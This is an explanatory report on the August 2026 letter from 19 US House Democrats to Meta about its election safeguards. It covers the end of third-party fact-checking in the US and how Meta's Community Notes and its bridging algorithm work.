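# The August 2026 letter from 19 US lawmakers on Meta's election safeguards

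## What the lawmakers wrote and asked

On August 17, 2026, Congressman Kevin Mullin and 18 other Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, about the November 3 elections. They said Meta had withdrawn safeguards against false information and that its approach was "inadequate to address the threats now facing American elections". They asked him nine questions and requested answers by September 18.

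Mullin's California district includes Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park. Lateefah Simon and former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also of California, signed with him. The other signers were Yassamin Ansari and Adelita Grijalva of Arizona; Greg Casar and Sylvia Garcia of Texas; Debbie Dingell and Shri Thanedar of Michigan; Dan Goldman, Joseph Morelle and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York; Donald Beyer of Virginia; Madeleine Dean of Pennsylvania; Valerie Foushee of North Carolina; Seth Magaziner of Rhode Island; Terri Sewell of Alabama; Adam Smith of Washington; and Nikema Williams of Georgia.

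No Republican signed the letter, though one had joined the last time one of its signers took up the subject. In October 2025, Dingell and August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, wrote to Zuckerberg to complain that Meta was profiting from fraudulent political ads that used AI to trick people out of money or personal information (Dingell and Pfluger, 2025). They cited an investigation of advertisers who had bought nearly 150,000 ads for almost $49 million over seven years. The August 2026 letter is mostly about what Meta does with ordinary posts rather than scams in paid ads.

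### Background

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, the short-text network Threads and the messaging service WhatsApp. The November 3, 2026 elections were midterms, which fall halfway through a president's term. Voters choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate.

Meta applies different rules to paid and organic content. Paid content is advertising that someone pays Meta to show. Organic content is everything that users post without paying Meta, from a family photo to a doctored video of a senator. Under the midterm plan that Meta published in February 2026, political advertisers must get authorized and say who paid, and Meta keeps their ads in a public library for seven years. Organic posts don't require that authorization. An influencer's post can still be organic in this sense if a campaign paid the influencer but nobody paid Meta.

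A deepfake is a realistic video, image or audio recording, made or altered with AI, of something that did not happen. A synthetic persona is an account that presents an invented, AI-generated person as real.

### The argument of the letter

The members began with third-party fact-checking, the program in which outside organizations rated posts for accuracy. Meta started it in 2016, amid concern about its influence on that year's elections, and announced the end of the US program in January 2025. The members reminded Zuckerberg that he had described the program to Congress as "industry-leading" in March 2021. They also objected that Meta kept fact-checking partnerships in other countries after ending them for American users. They cited an article from January 2025, but the point still held in early 2026, when Mia Garlick (2026), a regional policy director at Meta, told an Australian parliamentary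 inquiry that the company used "programs like fact-checking" against misinformation.

The members wrote that the program had worked with more than 90 independent organizations. Meta's *US 2024 Election Fact Sheet* puts the number of partners at nearly 100 "around the world", so the number that checked American posts was smaller.

The members next raised Meta's automated filters, which scan posts for breaches of the Community Standards, its published rules on what users may post. Meta relaxed the filters when it ended fact-checking, and the members quoted Zuckerberg's acknowledgment that the company would catch "less bad stuff". As a consequence, they cited white-supremacist propaganda and Holocaust denial on Instagram Reels, the app's short-video feed, where single clips drew millions of views before Meta slowed their spread. The evidence that the change caused this is thin. The members placed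 the clips "soon after" the change, but the *Fortune* article they relied on dates from November 2025, ten months later, and they offered no comparison with what Instagram had carried before. In a March 2026 announcement, Meta called the results of the changes positive. It had aimed to make fewer mistaken removals and to focus its own searches on the most severe content, such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud.

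Meta replaced fact-checking in the US with Community Notes, which are notes of context that users write and rate. The members complained that a note does not reduce a post's circulation, whereas Meta used to remove or down-rank (show to fewer people) content that fact-checkers or filters had flagged. Meta does not dispute this. Joel Kaplan, its global affairs officer, told Fox News shortly before the launch that posts with notes would face no limit on distribution and no penalty. Meta presented the change as part of restoring free expression, but the members saw it as shifting the work of checking news onto users, who may lack the time, resources or expertise to do it.

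The lawmakers next raised concerns about Meta's risk reviews, the internal checks it carries out before launching a new product, feature or algorithm change. Citing internal documents that NPR had reported in May 2025, they wrote that Meta could automate up to 90% of these reviews. They feared that an AI system might approve a change to how Meta's feeds rank posts, which a human safety team would once have examined, and that nobody would raise the risk to an election before the change reached voters. They added that current and former employees considered AI poorly suited to such judgments. They gave no example here of a harmful change that had been approved this way.

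Lastly, the lawmakers argued that people could now produce deceptive material in bulk without the resources of a state. Their main example was "Emily Hart", a conservative influencer invented by a 22-year-old medical student in India using AI tools. The account drew millions of views before Instagram removed it. They also cited deepfakes in the Senate races in Texas and Georgia, and a fake news bulletin in Ireland announcing that a presidential candidate had withdrawn.

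Before asking their questions, the members credited Meta with thousands of well-paid jobs and with "past leadership" on hard problems, including election integrity. In earlier election cycles, Meta had invited legislators to Menlo Park to see its election war rooms, an effort the members called "both substantial and effective". They were therefore comparing Meta with its own earlier practice. The letter does not mention the war rooms' successor, the Election Operations Center. Meta's midterm plan says the center brings together threat intelligence, engineering, legal and other staff to watch for abuse in real time.

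All the evidence in the letter comes from published journalism and Meta's own web pages. The lawmakers had no inside information about Meta's preparations, and in most of their questions they asked for facts that only the company has.

### The nine questions

In condensed form, the members asked:

1. How do Meta's staff and budget for US election integrity in 2026 compare with those of 2020 and 2024?
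2. What rules and enforcement apply to AI-generated political content outside advertising, such as deepfake videos, synthetic audio and impersonation accounts, and how long does Meta take on average to remove it from each platform?
3. Must influencers who receive money to spread political content disclose the payment and its source?
4. Must advertisers disclose AI-generated sound or images that would mislead a user?
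5. Do state and local election officials have a dedicated channel for reporting misleading content about voting? Who staffs it, and how quickly did Meta respond in 2025 and 2026?
6. How does Meta enforce Facebook's real-name policy, and how does it keep malicious bots off Instagram and Threads?
7. What must unpaid Facebook Pages, and pages that third parties run on other Meta platforms, disclose about who controls them, and does Meta verify it?
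8. What measured effect has Community Notes had since January 2025, and how does the volume of misinformation it flags compare with that of the fact-checking program?
9. How much content has Meta taken down for breaking its rules since January 2025, by platform, compared with 2023 and 2024?

Meta's February plan, which was already public, partly answers question 4 by requiring advertisers to disclose AI in political ads "in certain cases". It also bears on question 2, because users must disclose when they post photorealistic video or realistic-sounding audio that was digitally created or altered, and Meta may penalize those who do not. The plan gives no removal times and does not settle question 1. Its one large figure, more than $30 billion for safety and security over a decade, covers far more than American elections.

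In question 2, the members wrote that Meta's published election policies "focus largely on paid political advertising". They cited a summary of the plan in the trade publication Social Media Today, which also mentions the disclosure rule for organic video and audio. The plan also covers voting notices, Community Notes, scams and foreign influence operations. The claim is more accurate for the detailed election rules, such as the block on new political ads in the final week, because those rules apply mainly to advertisers.

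None of the nine questions is about risk review, although the members named its automation as one of their three main reasons for calling Meta's approach inadequate. Zuckerberg could have answered every question without mentioning the 90% figure. Question 9 covers how much Meta removed, but not how much it removed by mistake. A drop in removals since January 2025 could mean that Meta was missing more violations or wrongly deleting fewer legitimate posts, and the totals alone would not show which.

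### What "reliance on AI" refers to

On August 18 the Indian news agency IANS reported that the lawmakers had warned of Meta's "growing reliance on artificial intelligence". The phrase is the agency's own and does not appear in the letter. It is broader than the lawmakers' complaint about automation, which covered only some of Meta's uses of AI.

The lawmakers objected to AI in risk review, which decides whether a new feature or a change to an algorithm may launch. They did not mention a second large shift at Meta, in content enforcement, the work of finding and removing posts, ads and accounts that break the rules. In March 2026 Meta announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for this work and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) describes these vendors as companies such as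 Accenture, whose employees review posts by hand. Meta said that people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals from users whose accounts it had disabled.

Under Meta's enforcement plan, large language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests by June 2026, according to *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026), which drew on reporting by the *Financial Times*. Meta was aiming for 90% or more for some categories of violation by the end of the year. That target applies to decisions about users' posts, while the figure in the lawmakers' letter concerns assessments of Meta's own products.

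The members wanted more automated filtering, since they faulted Meta for scaling back the software that scans for hate speech and false information. This can be consistent with their objection to automated risk review, because a filter applies an existing rule to one post and a user can appeal the result, while a risk reviewer has to foresee how a change will affect a whole platform. The members did not state that distinction, but it fits their remark that AI is poor at "nuanced determinations".

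The lawmakers' phrase "proliferation of AI generated content" refers to what people post, using tools from any maker. The letter does not mention Meta's own image generator. Congressman Kevin Mullin's office did mention it in a press release issued the same day, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta's Rollback of Election Safeguards* (2026), writing that Meta had recently launched, and then removed, a tool for making deepfakes of users without their consent.

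The tool was a feature of Muse Image, a model that Meta launched on July 7, 2026. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), a user could tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into an AI image. The person received no notice and could prevent this only by opting out. Meta said that built-in protections blocked violent, sexual or defamatory images of real people. It dropped the feature on July 10, saying it had "missed the mark" (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). The press release cites no political use of the feature in those three days.

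### The first news reports

Accounts of the letter differ slightly on the number of lawmakers and the date it was sent. In the press release, Mullin leads "a coalition of 18 lawmakers", while IANS counted 19. The letter has 19 signatures, Mullin's and 18 others. The public broadcaster KQED reported on August 19 that Mullin had sent the letter on Tuesday (Jackson, 2026, *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta's Content Moderation 'Inadequate' Ahead of 2026 Midterms*). The letter is dated Monday, and the web version of the press release is time-stamped 17:20 UTC that day, early afternoon in Washington.

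Jackson linked the letter to a Bay Area race. State Senator Aisha Wahab, who was running for Eric Swalwell's former House seat, planned to file a complaint with the Federal Election Commission about a surge of suspicious accounts and bot-like activity in her race. Wahab told KQED that campaigns "can't be cyber investigators" and that finding coordinated fake accounts was Meta's job. On question 3, about paid influencers, Jackson quoted Daniel Kreiss, who teaches political communication at the University of North Carolina. He described a "massive political influencer economy" on these platforms that the public cannot see. Meta did not respond to KQED's request for comment.

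## How third-party fact-checking worked and why Meta ended it in the US

The fact-checking newsroom PolitiFact had worked with Meta since the program began in December 2016. In the first week of January 2025, it rated as False a Threads post claiming that "22 states will not be certifying the election". *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025) gave the post as an example of that week's checks and reported that Meta would drop its American partners.

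### From a post to a penalty

Meta's software looked for signs that a post like this contained a false claim, such as user reports, comments expressing disbelief and unusually fast sharing, and sent likely cases to fact-checkers. Fact-checkers could also find posts themselves. According to Meta's *How fact-checking works*, which now covers only the program outside the US, the company may show a suspect post lower in the feed before anyone has reviewed it.

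The fact-checkers chose which claims to examine. They called sources, consulted public data or authenticated images, then wrote an article setting out the evidence and picked one of six ratings. Meta defined the ratings in *Content ratings fact-checkers use* but did not change the ratings fact-checkers gave. Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content* (2024) sets out the consequences below, which were in force two months before Meta announced the end of the US program.

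| Rating | Meaning | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| False | No basis in fact, such as a fake quote or a disaster that never happened | Label, heavy down-ranking, no recommendations, no use in ads; repeat sharing brings account penalties |
| Altered | Media edited or synthesized in a misleading way, including with AI | Same as False |
| Partly False | Some factual errors, or a mix of true and false claims | Label, lighter down-ranking, no recommendations, no use in ads |
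| Missing Context | Implies a false claim without stating it | Label, no recommendations, no use in ads |
| Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might not recognize at once | Fact-checker's article attached on Facebook; no restrictions |
| True | Nothing inaccurate or misleading | Same as Satire |

The label linked to the fact-checker's article. Anyone who tried to share the post saw a warning first, and Meta notified people who had already shared it.

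Down-ranking did more to limit a post's reach. In 2018 Facebook said that a False rating reduced an article's future views by more than 80% on average (Lyons 2018, in *Hard Questions*). Lyons, a product manager at the company, did not explain how Facebook calculated the figure. By the 2024 election, American users could increase this down-ranking, turn it off or keep the default, according to Meta's fact sheet for that election. Posts kept their labels under every setting.

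Meta's software then searched for copies of the post a fact-checker had rated. It labeled and down-ranked identical or nearly identical posts, but generally left alone posts that made the same claim in other words, because a small change in phrasing can make a false statement true.

Accounts that repeatedly posted content rated False or Altered faced penalties for 90 days. Meta moved all their posts lower in the feed, including undisputed ones, and stopped recommending the accounts. Penalized pages, groups and websites also could not advertise or earn money. Users could appeal to the fact-checker, who could lift the rating if the user corrected the post.

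### Gaps in the program

Facebook did not send politicians' posts or ads to fact-checkers, which was the program's largest gap for elections. In *Facebook, Elections and Political Speech*, Clegg (2019), then the company's head of global affairs, defended the exemption by arguing that a private company should not referee political debate and that voters should judge what politicians say. He described one exception. If a politician shared a link, video or photo that fact-checkers had already debunked, Facebook would down-rank it and refuse it in ads. Poynter (2022) reported, citing an internal memo obtained by CNN, that the exemption covered Donald Trump again when he declared his candidacy in November 2022.

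The exemption for politicians did not cover political groups. In 2019 a left-leaning group ran an ad claiming that Senator Lindsey Graham, a Republican, supported the Green New Deal. Lead Stories, another American partner, rated it false and Facebook took it down, according to Poynter. If Graham's opponent had made the same claim in an ad, the fact-checkers could not have rated it. Community Notes is broader than the old program in this respect, because users can attach notes to politicians' posts, though not to ads.

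Fact-checking was also slow. Lyons acknowledged that a single review could take hours or even days, and that there were too few fact-checkers to examine every potentially false claim. A rating reduced only future views, so it did little about a post that had already gone viral. A false claim about polling hours posted on the morning of an election could mislead voters before a fact-checker finished reviewing it.

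The program covered deepfakes, but fact-checkers could not rate a video Altered if it already carried one of Meta's AI labels or another clear sign that AI had made it. They could still rate a separate false claim in the same post. After the 2024 elections, Clegg reported in Meta's *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during major elections that year. That figure covers only what fact-checkers rated, so it would leave out AI fakes they never reached and most of those with a clear label.

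### The letter's wording

In the August 2026 letter, Congressman Kevin Mullin and his colleagues wrote that Meta had previously "removed or down-ranked" whatever a fact-checker or an automated filter flagged. That description conflates fact-checking with automated filtering. When a fact-checker rated a post, Meta labeled it and, for the more serious ratings, down-ranked it. Meta did not remove ordinary posts because of these ratings, and stated in its rules: "We don't remove content just because it was fact-checked." It did reject paid ads that contained debunked claims, as the Graham case shows.

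Meta removed content under its own Community Standards, which its filters and reviewers enforced. Those rules ban misinformation that could contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with political processes, including some false claims about how to vote. Meta says on its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, that it still removes both kinds. Ending fact-checking in the US eliminated the labels, down-ranking and repeat-sharing penalties that were tied to it.

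The letter's count of more than 90 organizations matches the figure Michigan Public (2025) gave for the worldwide network. Only ten were US partners when Meta announced the change, one fewer than Meta had listed for the 2024 election. Fox News named them as AFP, Check Your Fact, FactCheck.org, Lead Stories, PolitiFact, Science Feedback, Reuters, TelevisaUnivision, The Dispatch and USA Today.

### Meta's case for ending it

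Zuckerberg and Kaplan gave their reasons on January 7, 2025, in a video and a written announcement. Zuckerberg said that fact-checkers had been "too politically biased" and had destroyed more trust than they had created, especially in the US. Kaplan said there was bias in what they chose to check. This is harder to rebut than a claim that the ratings were wrong, because a newsroom could rate every post correctly and still put one party at a disadvantage by checking mostly that party's posts. Each False rating reduced a post's reach and counted against the account.

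Kaplan's second argument was that fact-checkers had rated too much ordinary political speech. He wrote that because Meta labeled posts and reduced their distribution based on these ratings, a program meant to inform had become "a tool to censor". The rating definitions give this argument some support. Fact-checkers could rate an opinion Partly False if it rested on a false claim. They could also rate accurate statistics Missing Context if a post used them to imply a false conclusion, and reasonable people often disagree about what a statistic implies.

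The third argument was about who should judge. Under Community Notes, a note appears only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, a requirement Meta presented as a protection against bias. Many Americans did doubt professional fact-checkers. *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper on the Twitter project that became Community Notes, cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans thought fact-checkers would favor one side. In 2018, Lyons had already written that Facebook kept facing accusations of bias, and had asked whether any group of fact-checkers could be widely accepted as objective.

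The timing led critics to look for another motive. Trump was about to return to office and had threatened to send Zuckerberg to prison. Asked whether Zuckerberg was responding to his threats, Trump said, "Probably, yeah." Zuckerberg called the recent elections a "cultural tipping point" toward prioritizing speech. Lead Stories had signed a new contract with Meta only two weeks earlier, which suggests the company decided quickly, or at least told few people.

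### The fact-checkers' replies

The fact-checkers' best reply was to the charge of censorship. Schenk (2025), a co-founder of Lead Stories, wrote in *Meta Ends Third-Party Fact-Checking Partnership in the U.S* that labels and reduced distribution "were always 100% under the control of Meta". Neil Brown, president of the Poynter Institute, which owns PolitiFact, also said that Meta had always been in control. Schenk said that his organization had repeatedly asked Meta to change the size and wording of the labels, and that fact-checkers were unfairly blamed when Meta's automated systems labeled the wrong post.

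Kaplan's complaint about "real consequences" is an argument against Meta's penalties more than against professional fact-checking. If the penalties were too harsh, Meta could have softened them and kept the checks, for instance by leaving the label and the article on a post without reducing the post's reach.

Schenk responded to the accusation of bias by saying that neither Lead Stories nor the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which certified the partners, had ever received a complaint from Meta. Meta had required its partners to follow the network's code, which demands nonpartisanship. PolitiFact's editor objected that Zuckerberg had offered no examples or data (Sanders (2025), in *Meta breaks up with fact-checkers. Here's how it affects PolitiFact*). The partners were also more politically varied than his remark implied. They included The Dispatch, a conservative publication,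 and Check Your Fact, which belongs to the conservative Daily Caller.

These replies show that Meta had not substantiated its accusation, but they don't disprove it. Fact-checkers can break a code of conduct, and Meta may have had concerns it never raised. The most useful evidence would be a comparison of how many posts fact-checkers rated from each political side with how much false material each side was posting. Neither Meta nor the fact-checkers provided this comparison in the dispute.

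### Did the labels work?

The available studies predate 2025, so they are evidence about the old program, not about what happened after it closed. The most useful, a September 2024 paper by Cameron Martel and David Rand in *Nature Human Behaviour*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Participants judged true and false news posts, and a randomly chosen group saw warning labels on most of the false ones. On average, the labels reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. Sanders and Catalanello report that the reductions were nearly 13% and 17% among people who distrusted fact-checkers.

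Distrust therefore reduced the labels' effect but did not eliminate it. This is evidence against the idea that professional labels are useless with a skeptical audience. It doesn't test Zuckerberg's claim about trust, because a person can believe a false headline less and still come to resent the company that labeled it. The results of Meta's own survey, which it cited in 2021, were more favorable to the program than his claim. Of the people who had seen its warning screens, 63% thought Meta applied them fairly, and 74% thought they saw the right number or were open to seeing more.

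*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) bears more directly on the choice between experts and crowds. The researchers showed about 2,000 participants false posts with no label or with a warning from one of four sources: the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. All four warnings reduced trust in the posts. The AI tool's warning had the largest effect, followed by those from fact-checkers, other users and the platform. Warnings from fact-checkers also made people less willing to share the posts, while those from other users had no significant effect on sharing.

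People who distrusted the media responded less to fact-checkers' warnings than others did, which is consistent with Meta's argument. But they also responded less to warnings from other users, so replacing experts with a crowd did not overcome their distrust. Those user warnings are an imperfect comparison for Community Notes, which must win agreement across opposing groups and explain what is wrong with the post.

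All these experiments also make the real program look better in one respect, because participants saw the warning together with the post, whereas many Facebook users would have seen the post hours or days before a fact-checker rated it. There is much less evidence on down-ranking. The 80% figure is the company's own, from 2018, and it measures how many people saw an article, not what they believed. Even so, a post that fewer people see can mislead fewer people, and Community Notes has no equivalent to down-ranking.

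### The end in the US and the program abroad

The US program ended on Monday, April 7, 2025, three months after the announcement. Kaplan had given the date the previous Friday, writing that there would be "no new fact checks and no fact checkers" (Xinhua's *Meta to officially abandon fact-checking program in U.S* (2025)). Meta stopped letting its partners rate new content in the US, according to Fox Business' *Meta announces it will officially end fact-checking across its US platforms*.

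Under the rules it published that day, Meta would stop down-ranking fact-checked content for people in the US and stop counting such posts against accounts based there (Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact-checked content*). It kept the option of limiting certain hoaxes, mainly commercial ones.

The program continued outside the US. Meta renewed fact-checkers' contracts for 2026 but with less funding, according to media reports cited in the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*. Meta funds the board, but it operates separately, reviewing the company's content decisions and advising it on policy.

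On September 9, 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America. About three weeks earlier, the lawmakers had objected that other countries still had a safeguard Americans had lost. Fact-checking would continue in the 16 countries during the test, and the notes would not be public. Meta planned to publish the notes and move away from fact-checkers once the notes worked well, but it gave no date. Brazil, Meta's largest market in the region, was not included (Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026)).

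The Oversight Board urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking, partly because the notes often rely on fact-checkers' work (The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026)). The IFCN objected to Meta's choice of Latin American test countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela, when the board had advised against starting in places with severe polarization or organized disinformation. Meta did not address that criticism when Engadget asked about it, and a spokesperson said only that there were no changes to the fact-checking program "at this time" (Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026)).

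## How Community Notes works and what it catches

Since April 2025, Meta has relied on its users to add context to misleading posts in the United States. Users write and rate notes, and an algorithm uses the ratings to decide which notes the public sees. Meta took the idea and the original code from X, formerly Twitter, which began testing its version in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Most research on how well such notes work is about X, because X publishes its code and data and Meta has released far less.

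### From proposal to published note

If a Facebook post falsely claims that a county threw out thousands of mail ballots, only an approved contributor can write a note on it. Under the midterm plan that Meta (2026) published in February, contributors must be over 18, have an account in good standing that is more than six months old, and have a verified phone number or two-factor authentication. Meta admits applicants gradually and at random from a waiting list, partly to prevent organized groups from signing up together to target particular posts.

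The contributor may find the post in a feed of posts that other users think need context, or may open the menu on the post itself. The note can have up to 500 characters and must include one link to a supporting source, according to a document that Meta (2025) prepared for the Oversight Board. Meta hides the writer's name so that other contributors will judge the note and not the writer.

The proposed note then enters a second feed, where contributors mark it "helpful" or "not helpful" and pick a reason. Meta told the Oversight Board that it orders this feed by recency and the post's view count, and that notes with higher scores may appear more prominently. The feed does not prioritize political or urgent posts, so on the day before an election, the note about mail ballots would compete for raters with notes on unrelated subjects such as celebrities and health.

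If the note scores high enough and doesn't break the Community Standards, Meta publishes it. Readers see a shortened version in a small banner at the bottom of the post and have to tap "see more" for the full text and the link. The note stays attached when people share the post, even in private groups. Meta also notifies users who had already reposted the post or commented on it. *Beyond Community Notes* (2025), which compares the systems of Meta, X, TikTok and YouTube, points out that such notifications can reach people who saw a post before it had a note. Contributors can keep rating a note for two weeks after it appears, and enough unfavorable ratings can remove it. After two weeks, Meta locks the note's status.

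A post with a note keeps its full reach, even during a crisis. Its author receives no strike and can still earn money from it, but cannot appeal the note. Meta has said it is exploring a way for authors to request more ratings.

In the feed where contributors look for posts to annotate, Meta gives less prominence to posts that its software classifies as probable rule violations but that nobody has yet confirmed. The Board observed that these posts may be the ones that most need context, and that the practice makes them less likely to get it.

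### The bridging algorithm

If a simple majority could publish a note, the larger political camp on a platform could attach any note it liked to the other side's posts. Birdwatch at first required 84% of ratings to be "helpful", but researchers found that organized groups might still abuse the system. The paper *Birdwatch* describes how Twitter's engineers replaced that rule with a bridging algorithm, which favors notes rated helpful across opposing groups over notes that are just popular.

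The algorithm tries to predict how each contributor will rate each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the general tendency of contributors to call notes helpful.
- i_u is how generous one particular rater, u, is compared with the others.
- f_u is that rater's viewpoint, a positive or negative number.
- f_n is the viewpoint of the note, n, on the same scale. The product f_u · f_n raises the prediction when rater and note are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
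- i_n is the helpfulness that remains once the model has accounted for everything else. It serves as the note's score.

The software adjusts all these numbers until the predictions match the real ratings as closely as possible. It has no data on who is a Democrat or a Republican, and it gives two people similar values of f_u because they have rated the same notes in similar ways.

X publishes a note if i_n is at least 0.40, the note's viewpoint, f_n, is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several further checks. The threshold for i_n was 0.40 in 2022 and was still 0.40 when *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) examined X's rules in November 2026.

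A small example shows why agreement within one camp is not enough. Suppose μ is 0.5 and every rater is equally generous, so i_u is always 0. The raters fall into two camps, one with f_u = +1 and the other with f_u = −1.

| Who rates the note helpful | i_n | f_n | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of the first camp, none of the second | 0 | 0.5 | Not published |
| All of the first camp, half of the second | 0.25 | 0.25 | Not published |
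| All of the first camp, 80% of the second | 0.40 | 0.10 | Barely published |
| Everyone | 0.5 | 0 | Published |

In the first row, the model predicts 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (1 × 0.5) = 1 for the first camp and 0.5 + 0 + 0 + (−1 × 0.5) = 0 for the second. Both predictions are exactly right. Viewpoint alone explains the ratings, so i_n is 0 and the note scores 0. In the last row, both camps reacted in the same way, so viewpoint explains nothing, and the model can correctly predict 1 only by setting i_n to 0.5.

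The size of the camps doesn't change i_n in this example. If 90 raters from the first camp liked a note and 10 from the second rejected it, the note would have passed Birdwatch's old 84% rule with 90% "helpful" ratings, but its i_n would still be 0.

The real system adds regularization, a penalty on large values that keeps a few ratings from having too much effect on the model's estimates. The penalty on μ, i_u and i_n is 0.15, five times the 0.03 penalty on the two viewpoint terms. The model therefore uses viewpoint to account for ratings where it can, and raises i_n only for what viewpoint can't explain.

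Regularization also holds back notes with few ratings. By Laprevotte's calculation, every note on X in effect starts with about nine imaginary ratings that give it no credit. Its score is

i_n = r̄ · k / (k + 8.97)

where k is the number of ratings and r̄ is the average amount by which they exceed what the model expects from the raters and their viewpoints. For the note in the last row of the table, r̄ is 0.5. After 10 unanimous ratings it would score only 0.26, and it would need 36 to reach 0.40. If the raters were harder to please, with μ at 0.2, a unanimous "helpful" would count for more and nine ratings would be enough. In practice a note on X needs at least about ten, according to Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. They belong to the team that runs the program.

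Meta's system works on the same principle as the example above, but it may not use X's figure of 0.40. Meta told the Board that it "initially built" the system on X's algorithm, and it now describes two measures. "Helpfulness" counts the helpful ratings from contributors who have rated a minimum number of notes. "Consensus" measures whether those ratings come from people who disagreed about earlier notes. Meta combines the two into one score and publishes notes that score above an undisclosed threshold. It said it could not give an exact number of ratings, because the number depends on who is rating.

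### Why notes on election claims often fail

The algorithm measures agreement, and accuracy helps a note only if raters on both sides recognize it. Suppose the note on the mail-ballot post is correct and links to the county's audit. If most raters on one side believe the county's officials are lying, they may rate the note unhelpful, which would put it in the first or second row of the table.

Renée DiResta, who has studied election rumors for several cycles, built an AI program to write notes on X about the midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) concluded that "consensus has its limits". She wrote that Trump's movement had come to hold as an article of faith that elections are rigged and that journalists, researchers and fact-checkers lie about it. A rater who believes this is unlikely to rate a note helpful if it cites any of them. Notes that correct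 the date of an election or the closing time of a polling place probably have a better chance, since people in both parties want to know when they can vote.

The same requirement protects politicians from notes that express only their opponents' opinions. It also seems to select notes that persuade. In an April 2022 survey, Twitter's engineers showed some users misleading tweets with notes the algorithm had chosen, and others the tweets alone. Those who saw the notes were about 26% less likely to agree with the claims, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier wave of the survey, Republicans found the algorithm's choices more helpful than those of simpler methods by about 10 percentage points. These findings apply only to notes that score well, so they don't cover false claims on which no note can win agreement.

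Notes can fail because too few people rate them, as well as because raters disagree. Laprevotte examined 529,847 notes on X that met every condition in his reconstruction of the main scoring model except the threshold for i_n. About a third had ratings that were good enough to pass, but too few of them. Among the older notes in that group, 44% received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day. Many accurate notes may therefore stay hidden because few people looked at them.

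A hostile group could also deliberately block a note. The Board cited a simulation based on X in which 5% to 20% of raters, acting together, could suppress particular helpful notes. Meta told the Board that it watches for such behavior and had not found any. Meta's two-week rating period would still leave time for a group to get a note taken down if it appeared in the last days of a campaign.

### How many misleading posts get a note

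Meta gave its first substantial figures on Community Notes on September 10, 2025, five months after it ended fact-checking in the US. More than 70,000 contributors had written more than 15,000 notes, and Meta had published 6% of them (Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*). That is about 900 notes, or roughly six a day across Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

A low publication rate is normal for this kind of system. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that the rate on X is about 10% and falling, and that turnover among note authors is high. The rate also doesn't measure how many false posts went uncorrected, since some of the rejected notes were presumably wrong or unnecessary.

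By September 2026, Meta was reporting 1.4 million contributors in the US, according to Engadget, twenty times as many as a year earlier. The two counts may not be comparable, because Meta had meanwhile begun testing a feature that let any user rate a note. That same month, Meta announced that the daily volume of Community Notes in the US was double that of the old fact-checks.

This claim bears on question 8 in the lawmakers' letter, published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026), which asked how the volume of misinformation flagged by notes compared with that flagged by the fact-checking program. A ratio only partly answers that question. It does not show how many posts carry a note or how many people see them. Nor does it show whether the posts contain misinformation, because contributors can also add context to opinions and confusing posts.

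The publication Indicator checked for corrective notes on the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0% had one, compared with 20.5% of the posts on X that AFP had fact-checked. Some of the Instagram posts without a note spread falsehoods about childhood vaccination, promoted nicotine pouches as healthy or alleged fraud in New York City's mayoral election.

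Meta replied that on a given day it labels twice as many posts with notes as it did under the fact-checking program. It added that its system is newer than X's and needs time to become established.

Both claims can be true, because Meta counted all posts with notes while Indicator checked a particular group. Suppose fact-checkers once labeled 100 American posts a day and notes now appear on 200. Meta's claim would be true even if nearly all 200 were posts no fact-checker would have chosen, such as miscaptioned animal videos or misleading product demonstrations. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told Indicator she feared that "the claims that matter most, especially the polarizing ones, go unnoted".

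Indicator's figure covers only one fact-checker, AFP, and one of Meta's three platforms, and the posts AFP chose to check are not a random sample of false posts. The figure also counts only published notes, so it doesn't show whether contributors ignored the other posts or wrote notes on them but failed to agree.

X did nearly seven times better than Meta on posts checked by the same agency, even though Meta built its system on X's algorithm and both require agreement across camps. This suggests that much of Meta's gap comes from its younger program and less from the bridging requirement itself. X also had help from AI programs, which it has allowed to propose notes since September 2025. Human contributors then rate those notes. Miller and colleagues report that one such program, run by X's own team, wrote 52% of the notes X published in June 2026. Meta told the Board that it did not plan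 to let AI programs submit notes, although contributors may use AI to help write their own.

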